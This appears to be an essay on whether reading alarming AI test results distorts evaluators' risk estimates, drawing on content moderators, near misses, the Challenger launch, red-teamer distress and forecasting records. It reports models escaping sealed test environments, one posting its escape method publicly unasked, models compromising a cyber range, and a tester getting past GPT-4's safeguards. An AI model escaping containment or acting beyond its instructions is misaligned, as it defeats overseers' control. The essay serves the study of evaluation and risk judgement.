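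Not all of these beliefs make the world seem more dangerous. Someone who decides that the witnesses to a school shooting were never there has, if anything, less reason to worry about school shootings. Repetition seems to have moved these moderators towards whatever the posts claimed. Similarly, in many psychology experiments, people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. This could happen to evaluators too. In the Claude incidents, for instance, the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation, and a person who reads that explanation often enough may find it more convincing than they should.

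Randy also slept with a gun beside him and searched his house for intruders every morning. Part of his job was to check other moderators' decisions, and some of those moderators had threatened to beat him up in the car park, so he had reasons to be afraid apart from the videos.

About 1,000 moderators worked at the Phoenix site, and a dozen interviews can't show how many of them changed their beliefs. A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that the stories didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience, and a manager at the site said most of the content was mild.

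### Getting used to it

Many content moderators react less over time, which psychologists call desensitisation. In Spence and Bifulco's interviews, moderators seemed to develop the ability to shut down emotionally over their first few months. One moderator compared colleagues to robots. A dog owner still couldn't bear videos of people abusing animals. A couple of moderators wondered whether being able to do the job meant something was wrong with them.

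Some of the apparent hardening may be due to who stays in the job. If people whose reactions don't fade tend to quit, a team of veterans will look calmer than a team of recruits even if no individual has changed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first week, including those who leave.

A moderator can become desensitised to the material and still develop a darker view of the world. One of the 11 moderators coped by treating the material as a television series to analyse, and said this was working. The moderator also told the interviewers, "I guess I know now how dark the world can be."

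The two changes would affect different parts of an evaluator's risk estimate. A darker view of people would raise the estimated chance that somebody misuses a model. A weaker reaction to transcripts could lead the evaluator to underestimate a new capability. The two errors might cancel out, and correcting only one would then make the overall estimate less accurate.

### When most alarms are false

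People also stop responding to alarms because most of them are false. Security analysts have this problem when they monitor company networks, where attacks are rare. Suppose a network has 100,000 events a day, of which 10 belong to an attack. If the monitoring software flags all 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 1,000 harmless events, only about 1% of its alerts are real.

An analyst who assumes that any given alert is a false alarm will be right 99% of the time. Security staff call it alert fatigue when analysts start skimming alerts or closing them unread, and so miss the real ones. This can happen without fear playing any part. In laboratory experiments, people searching pictures for a target also miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare.

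The analyst can be well calibrated in judging that a single alert is probably false, yet wrongly conclude that nobody is attacking, when the same figures imply 10 attack events every day. An evaluator could make the same error with a test that often flags harmless behaviour, by correctly discounting each flag but forgetting that some are real.

A false alarm doesn't always make people ignore the next warning. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role when the same people decided whether to leave for Hurricane Fran later that year. But these people had evacuated unnecessarily once, so the finding may not hold for people who get a thousand false alerts a day.

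### Narrow escapes

A near miss differs from a false alarm because the danger was real and only luck prevented harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that people often become less careful after a near miss. Students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got about the same ratings as the successful one, and both did significantly better than the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't.

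Bayes' rule shows why counting a near miss as a success is a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a spacecraft's design is flawed. A flawed design has a near miss on 20% of flights and a disaster on 2%. A sound design has a near miss on 2% and a disaster on 0.1%. The next flight should change an engineer's estimates as follows:

| What happens on the flight | Chance that the design is flawed | Chance of disaster on the following flight |
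|---|---|---|
| (Before the flight) | 10% | 0.29% |
| Nothing goes wrong | 8% | 0.25% |
| A near miss | 53% | 1.1% |

The crew comes home safely from both a routine flight and a near miss, but the near miss should nearly quadruple the estimated risk of disaster. An engineer who records it as just another safe flight will instead lower the estimate to less than a quarter of what it should be.

Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate, and conclude from their experiments that a near miss reduced the felt risk without necessarily changing the calculated risk. An evaluator who has grown used to alarming results might therefore recommend fewer precautions while still giving the same probability of disaster. Anyone who checked only the stated probabilities would miss the change.

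How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect. In a 2012 paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling among people with varying levels of expertise. According to their summary, which Schneier (2015) reprints in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, but wanted more protection when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The same event can be seen either way, as when a tree happens to stop a mudslide short of a house.

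Some people lean towards one interpretation whatever the event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale that measures this tendency. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to an imagined near miss. The kind of expertise people have may also matter. AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, has published the view that few people other than safety professionals routinely treat near misses as warnings. The NASA staff in the first experiment had plenty of technical knowledge but still gave a lucky manager similar ratings to a good one.

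### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. After some flights, engineers found that gas had eroded the seals, which wasn't supposed to happen. They made repairs and adjustments, such as adding heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Over several years, NASA came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk.

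The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Her *System Effects* attributes it partly to three features of the warnings. Some were mixed, because a shuttle flight with damage would be followed by one with less, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. Others seemed weak, because they arose in conditions so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Eventually the damage was so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

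In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, managers at the company overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, though she had expected to find that managers had broken the rules. She also found that each decision to keep flying had made sense to the people who made it.

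The space shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's final launch, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of getting through the first 24 without one.

Some people who worked with the O-rings were still worried about them. The Thiokol engineers opposed the launch, but didn't have enough data to persuade NASA. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Two of the 135 shuttle missions eventually ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers who handled the damaged parts had estimated the risk much better than their managers.

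Vaughan's account suggests one reason for the difference. Senior officials depended on the project teams for information, and each team's conclusion that the erosion was safe to fly with became the starting point for the next review. An official at the top could read years of reassuring conclusions without having to look at a burnt seal. The second disaster followed the same pattern. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003, and the program manager initially discounted foam as a cause because "We were comfortable with it."

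Hindsight may distort this evidence. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses, but that doesn't mean most near misses lead to disasters. Investigators search the records for warnings after a disaster, and have little reason to do so after a year without one.

### Twenty alarming results and no disaster

Consider an evaluator who has seen twenty alarming results, none of which led to a disaster. How much reassurance should the evaluator take from that? It depends on how likely each result was to lead to one:

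| Chance that each result leads to a disaster | Chance of no disaster after 20 results |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 14% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |

Anyone who thought each result had an even chance of ending in disaster was almost certainly wrong. But the record is only weak evidence about whether the chance is 1% or 5%, either of which would be alarming for a large disaster. An evaluator who had considered those two figures equally likely should now favour 1% by about 70 to 30.

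Even this much reassurance is justified only if a disaster could have followed each time. If the model was in a sealed test network, and the company fixed the problem or held the model back, the evaluator can't learn from the lack of a disaster how dangerous the model would have been without those steps. Results from last year's models are also weak evidence about a new one that can do more, whereas the shuttle kept roughly the same design from one flight to the next.

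Evaluators' feelings may not follow this arithmetic. Whether repeated exposure makes them more or less alarmed probably depends first on whether they see harm. Moderators see people who have already been hurt, and many become more fearful or distrustful. NASA's managers saw damaged seals and then a safe landing, and became comfortable. A tester who measures whether models can break into practice networks is more like the managers. A red-teamer who reads violent or sexual output is more like the moderators, although Gonzalez and Matias point out that AI-generated material may not depict a real situation.

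Being able to act on a warning could reduce distress, but it could also create false confidence. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who coped by tackling the source of a problem were less distressed and had fewer trauma symptoms, while those who coped by avoidance had more. (People who are less distressed may also find it easier to tackle problems.) NASA's engineers acted on warnings, and each repair that preceded a safe flight made them more confident than they should have been. An AI company that adds a safeguard after every alarming result could make its evaluators overconfident in the same way.

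The number of false warnings matters too, but people can easily miscount them. If a model completed a simulated attack, the report that it could do so was true, even if no one later used the model to attack a real company. Colleagues who took the report as a prediction of disaster may count it as a false alarm. After twenty such reports, they may stop reading them, and the evaluator may start to wonder whether they are right.

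In July, Anthropic described the Claude incidents in a way that made it natural to blame a misconfigured test, whereas in September it put more of the blame on the models. Readers could reasonably change their minds somewhat, because Anthropic had learned more by then. But if Tinsley and Dillon are right, the September wording would make readers more cautious even if the facts in both accounts were identical.

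An evaluator of dangerous capabilities who rarely sees any harm follow is probably more likely to become too calm than too frightened. This is a guess based on shuttle flights and laboratory experiments, but a company could easily test it. It could take the first alarming transcript the evaluator rated, change the names and dates, mix it in with new ones, and compare the two ratings.

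## What do AI red-teamers and evaluators say the work has done to them?

AI red-teamers say that the work has given them nightmares, guilt and images they can't forget, and some people who build or test advanced models say they are frightened of what the models can do. They rarely say how high they thought the risk was beforehand, so their accounts, though good evidence of how the work makes people feel, are weak evidence of whether it makes their risk estimates better or worse.

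### Playing the attacker

In January 2024 Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote in the Boston Globe about their own red-teaming, during which they had seen a dead face hanging by its hair from a fist. They expected to remember it "for way too long". Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) quote this account in *When Testing AI Tests Us* and argue that red-teaming can hurt people in a way that content moderation doesn't. A moderator reviews what somebody else has posted, whereas a red-teamer has to think like an attacker, coax the model past its safeguards, record the output, judge how harmful it could be, and start again. Someone testing for racist output, for instance, may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of white supremacists. Pendse and colleagues call this interactional labour and think it can leave people ashamed of what they did as well as disturbed by what they saw.

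Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. American veterans who killed people in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. But both groups had actually killed, whereas red-teamers know that nobody is being hurt.

A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment comes closer. Participants gave what looked like electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. They knew she wasn't real, yet they showed physical signs of stress. Even those who could communicate with her only by text showed some stress, though less. Typing cruel requests to a chatbot could plausibly have a similar effect. The experiment measured reactions during only one session, so it can't show that the distress lasts.

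The most direct evidence is a 2024 interview study by Zhang and colleagues. According to Pendse and colleagues, the red-teamers in it described guilt, moral injury, bad sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance (being constantly on the lookout for danger). Some had also come to see themselves differently because of the work, as some content moderators do. Interviews like these show that red-teamers have these experiences, but not how often, or how well the same people slept before they took the job.

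Anthropic got a more positive result in 2022, when it gave several measures of well-being to the crowdworkers who attacked its early chatbot. They felt good about the task. The two findings are compatible. Tricking a chatbot can be fun for an afternoon, and a crowdworker who hates it can presumably do something else, while a full-time red-teamer has to come back the next day. A questionnaire filled in just after the task would also miss nightmares that began a month later. Anthropic's result is a good reason not to assume that all red-teamers are suffering, but it is old and tells us little about people who do the work for years.

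As with content moderators, most of these symptoms don't necessarily change anyone's risk estimate. Hypervigilance might, because someone who always expects danger may well think it more likely.

Playing the attacker could also directly raise or lower a tester's risk estimate. A tester who has spent a week imagining how an extremist would use a model can easily picture such misuse, which may make it seem common. But the tester also knows how hard it was to get the model to cooperate. Someone who reads only the final transcript wouldn't know if it took 200 attempts and a good deal of skill. Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is larger.

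### Surprised by a model

Some testers are alarmed more by what a model can do than by what it produces. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, found that it would help with almost anything. When he played an activist who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading people in the field. OpenAI later gave him a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, but he easily got around its safeguards. Labenz became worried enough about the company's controls to contact a board member.

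Labenz has since said he was partly reassured when he learned that OpenAI had been doing more safety work than it had told its testers about. This is one of the few accounts in which a tester describes becoming less alarmed. Labenz had seen the model's behaviour for himself but knew little about the company's other precautions. Many outside testers must be in the same position, because they see a model's worst behaviour but have to guess at the safeguards.

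Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was eating a sandwich in a park when he got an email from a copy of Claude Mythos Preview that wasn't supposed to have internet access. He called it an "uneasy surprise". The model was following instructions to try to escape from its sealed test computer and contact the researcher, but its success was still evidence of capability. More worryingly, it also posted details of its method on obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

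The email makes a much better story than the web posts, so most people who hear about the incident will remember the email and the sandwich. But the posts matter more, because they are evidence that the model would go beyond its instructions, whereas the email shows only that it could follow them. An evaluator who based a risk estimate on how surprised they felt would give the email too much weight.

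### Stress at the AI Security Institute

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several people at Britain's AI Security Institute had taken leave or had professional counselling because of their mental health. Four people with knowledge of the matter blamed the intense testing before each new model's release and the speed at which the technology was improving and spreading, according to the Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we building a monster?").

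The first cause is a heavy workload, which could wear people out in any office. The second is fear about AI, or something close to it. It's also hard to tell whether "several" is unusually many without knowing how many people take leave from other government bodies with similar deadlines. None of these people gave a probability. So the report is good evidence that some evaluators were under serious strain, but it doesn't establish that the test results caused it.

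Two months later, the institute's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). As evidence, they wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a passage of the letter quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

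Nothing in either story supports linking the two and dismissing the letter as the work of an exhausted and frightened staff. Other people can check the directors' claim about how companies build their models, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the directors' mood. The directors also don't sound panicked, since they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain".

"Could" and "highly uncertain" are too vague to be a risk estimate. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance of losing control of AI could have signed the letter, and so could someone who thought the chance was 60%. If the institute repeats the same words in a year, nobody will be able to tell whether its directors have changed their minds.

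Some of the uncertainty disappeared within a day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the hearing at which Burnham, the prime minister, read parts of the letter aloud. One passage called it highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. Burnham then remarked that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the letter, so its readers would have thought the institute more confident than it was in that passage. The message became more alarming over two steps, whereas Jagiello and Hills saw this happen over eight in their experiment.

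Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. This is evidence about harm, which a test in a practice network can't provide. Some of the increase may have come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, since the subject was in the news all month. Even so, that figure would be a better reason for an official to raise an estimate of this year's attacks than the distress of colleagues at the institute.

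### A resignation and the replies to it

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why in posts on X that more than 100 million people saw overnight. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. He told the BBC that AI staff were "genuinely frightened" and that there was "a strong chance" of humanity ending in the near term if AI development did not slow soon (The News International, *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, 2026).

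On the dangers of AI itself, he mostly cited things that anyone could observe. He predicted systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power, and wrote that "we have all witnessed the progress" in these areas. He resigned after a summer in which both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so those incidents were public knowledge too.

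Coxon's inside information was mainly about people. He wrote that executives and senior researchers toned down their language in the press and were more fearful in private. If that is right, it is a reason to read their public statements as understated. Their private fears aren't separate evidence that AI is dangerous, unless those fears rest on something they haven't disclosed.

There is some reason to think Coxon is sincere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he gave up money to say this and had nothing to gain from making the company's products sound powerful. That shows how strongly he holds his belief, but not whether it is accurate. He also told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, that the development of AI didn't look very different from "Terminator".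 The comparison helps people picture the danger, but it isn't evidence of how likely the danger is.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

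Hubinger's numerical estimate is a poor example of what alarming evaluations do to people, although he must have seen plenty of them. His reason for concern is the lack of a plan, which is a fact about the state of research and would be equally true even if every model behaved perfectly.

A figure like "more than 10%" also can't show whether someone has changed their mind. If a series of alarming results raised a researcher's estimate from 11% in January to 40% by September, "more than 10%" would be true both times.

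Phrases such as "a strong chance" are worse, because people can mean very different odds by them. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

In February 2026 an OpenAI employee wrote that he could "finally feel" the existential threat from AI. The word "finally" suggests that he had known the arguments for some time and that his emotional reaction to them had changed. This may be common. Viewers of *The Day After* became more worried about nuclear war without thinking it more likely, and somebody who has agreed for years that AI might be catastrophic could have the same experience while watching a new model work. If so, his estimate of the risk need not have changed. But his estimate may also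 have been too low until the feeling corrected it. We can't tell which from his post, and he may not know himself, since people in Fischhoff and colleagues' surveys misremembered estimates they had made only a year earlier.

Other staff mainly objected to the pace of development. The researchers in Huo's (2026) NPR report, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, thought the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable and autonomous systems while safety fell behind. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test environment.

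So many signatures are good evidence of widespread concern, and the timing suggests that the escape contributed to it. But even someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% has reason to want the option of slowing down, so the letter doesn't show what the signatories' estimates were or whether the escape had raised them.

People outside the companies reacted differently to the same events. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. The two groups may not disagree, since the security experts were judging incidents that had already happened, while Coxon was talking about systems that don't exist yet. Someone could accept both the experts' view of the incidents and Hubinger's 10%. The security experts, who deal with break-ins every day, may also have grown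 too used to them, or the insiders may have spent too long among people with the same fears.

Insiders can be both alarmed and wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement. One remembered case proves little, and we would need a proper record of forecasts to tell whether people close to the technology forecast better than others.

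### How common is distress?

The researcher Spencer Greenberg has discussed a survey of 80 people working on AI, animal welfare and other causes, which is often taken to describe AI safety workers alone. In it, 54% reported anxiety or worry, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Even with random sampling, the 54% figure could easily be off by 11 points in either direction. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and those who were struggling may have been keener to do so.

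The most common complaint was difficulty switching off from work (68%), and the least common of those listed was fear of death (22%). We might have expected something closer to the reverse order if dread of an AI catastrophe were the main problem. Few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder, and most kept working.

One objection is that these problems come from being young and ambitious in a competitive job. Early-career academics report many of them too, even though they don't usually worry that their research will cause a global catastrophe.

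| Problem | The 80 respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students had such thoughts frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of 15,626 PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
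| Thinking of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving over their mental health |

The questions were too different for the table to show which group is worse off. Many more people will admit to worrying than have clinically significant anxiety, so the gap in the second row may not reflect a real difference between the groups.

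Those who think AI safety work is especially hard on people reply that academia is notorious for low pay, insecure jobs and too many applicants, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy as academics, they argue, something else must be the cause, and the prospect of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

The reply would be stronger if AI safety jobs were secure. Many newcomers move between fellowships that last a few months each, and they have to apply again every time. One well-known programme has recently accepted only 4 to 7% of its applicants. Funding for the field as a whole doesn't do much for someone whose stipend is about to end. Some of these people are surely distressed by what they think AI will do, but a survey like this can't separate that distress from the effect of an insecure job. It would be better to compare evaluators with other staff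 at the same organisation, on the same kind of contract, who never see test results.

### Who speaks, and what they can say

Evaluators often can't say publicly what alarmed them. Gillespie and colleagues note that red-teamers employed by a company may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaching a non-disclosure agreement, and that outside researchers get little opportunity to study commercial red teams. Pendse and colleagues add that companies encourage, and sometimes require, red-teamers to keep the weaknesses they find secret. There are sensible security reasons for this, but it means an evaluator may be allowed to tell a journalist "I'm frightened" without being allowed to add that the model succeeded twice in 300 attempts. The public then hears about the fear but lacks the results needed to judge whether it was justified.

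The evaluators who speak publicly are also unlikely to be typical. Imagine 1,000 evaluators, of whom 100 are badly frightened. If 10% of the frightened ones speak publicly and only 1% of the others do, the public will hear from 10 frightened evaluators and 9 others. More than half of the speakers will be badly frightened, although only a tenth of all evaluators are.

The bias can also run the other way. Employees waiting for shares to vest have a reason to keep quiet, and if Coxon is right that senior people tone down their language, the companies' staff are less calm than they appear in public statements. On the other hand, Huamani notes that sceptics see the companies' own warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Nobody knows the net effect of these pressures, so we can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a few points.

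Statements also come in clusters. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, both answered Coxon's post within about a day. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Hubinger and Marks may have held the same views for years and taken the opportunity to say so. A week of alarming statements is therefore evidence that speaking had become easier, but only weak evidence that anyone's risk estimate had changed.

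Even if every evaluator spoke freely, workload would make it hard to tell why their risk estimates change. The hardest weeks at the AI Security Institute come just before a company releases a powerful new model, which is also when staff are likely to see their most alarming results. An evaluator whose estimate rises during such a week may be responding to the results, to fear of them, or to exhaustion. Recording estimates before and after each test wouldn't separate these causes by itself. The institute would also have to look at the unusual weeks when staff were overworked but the results were unremarkable, or when the results were alarming but the workload was normal.

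## Have the people closest to AI test results forecast better than others?

People close to AI have forecast its capabilities somewhat better than other people over the past two years, though most of them still underestimated them. There is no comparable record for harm. The catastrophes that worry insiders most haven't happened, and their smaller warnings were partly right or still can't be judged. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because insiders differ from other people in many ways besides how many alarming transcripts they have read.

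### Forecasts of what AI could do

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

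Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
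| Length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the first two questions, his forecasts were higher than most people's and still much too low.

These misses are related. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, and he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, so anyone who had bet on it did well on nearly every question, but they would have done badly on nearly all of them if progress had slowed. Company leaders usually predict fast progress, and 18 months of fast progress can't show whether they would have foreseen a slowdown.

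Part of the error was arithmetical, a mistake that calm and frightened people could both make. If a model's test score goes from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, the next three results will be 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who expects another two points each time will predict 6%, 8% and 10%. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated this, and that his forecasts improved once he had.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern when it checked forecasts from a tournament it had run three years earlier. Superforecasters and experts had estimated existential risks and answered many shorter-term questions, including whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, and it happened. The superforecasters' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84. A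 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

Over the whole tournament, however, the experts were only about as accurate as the other group. Participants who thought a long-run catastrophe likely did about as well on the short-term questions as those who thought it unlikely. This is one of the few direct comparisons of worry with accuracy, but the worried participants may not have seen any alarming test results.

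Technical knowledge alone wasn't enough to forecast well either. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%.

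Some of the most alarmed forecasters erred in the other direction, overestimating the pace of progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years and, in one of its two endings, kills everyone. One of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the figure to about 75%, which means that a development that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality. That error is small compared with Todd's forecast that models would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. They reached 94% in September 2026.

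The two men were grading their own work, and the scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, not their median estimate. At least one of its predictions was also too slow. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. So two worried forecasters came closer than most calm ones. But their forecast may have caused their fear, since anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 has reason to be afraid.

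AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, shows a less flattering record. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four wrong predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. The site counts a prediction as wrong once its deadline passes, whereas Todd is fairly lenient about a delay of a year. It also deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Most of the wrong predictions were partly about how people would use AI at work, which depends on much more than what AI can do.

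### The evaluators' own surprise

None of these groups consists of evaluators. The closest thing to an evaluators' forecast comes from AISI. In April, Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network. AISI then built harder networks and spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security than the April network, and nobody deliberately planted a way in.

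In November, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on this cyber range with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

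AISI's staff had watched Mythos Preview succeed in April, and few people outside the AI companies knew more about how fast models were improving. If alarming results generally made evaluators overestimate the next model, we would have expected the staff to be less surprised than they were.

This is only one case, and de Zoete didn't say what date or probability the institute had in mind. He was also writing after the result, when people tend to misremember what they expected. A team that has spent five months securing a network may overestimate its defences, whatever it thinks of the attackers. AISI also wanted a test that would be useful for a while, so it would presumably have built something harder if it had expected the next models to pass. Because of this selection effect, organisations that build tests this way will be surprised by success more often than by failure, even if their views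 of AI are well calibrated in general.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, but 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

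Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public. It adds that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, and that the researchers attribute the gap to different experience of AI rather than different theories of the job market.

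Experience is a plausible explanation. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cuts the time a task takes by at least three-quarters, compared with 26% of the public. People who see such time savings every day may well expect more of the next model.

Another Anthropic survey gives some reason to doubt that using AI a lot makes people expect faster progress. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that users' expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent", regardless of experience. Perhaps even beginners who choose to use Claude are more optimistic than the average adult, or perhaps the experience that matters is one only staff get, such as seeing unreleased models.

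We can't score either group yet, and doing so in 2031 will be hard. The 91% is the share of people who expect a discovery, not the probability they assign to it. If everyone at Anthropic thought the chance was 55%, nearly all of them might say they expected a discovery, just as they would if they were 99% sure. People could also disagree about what counts as "Nobel-level". A month after the survey, OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Some people would count a result like that, but others wouldn't because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

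The survey mostly concerns capability and the economy, so even if the staff clearly forecast better than others, that wouldn't show that they are good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### Job losses and GPT-2

Some forecasts of harm have been too high while forecasts of capability were too low. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of people in a 2025 business survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce. A year later, 14% reported a reduction, yet 39% expected one in the following year. They may be right this time, since the models have improved a lot. But the share who had expected cuts was more than twice the share who reported them, so respondents should probably be less confident about the timing.

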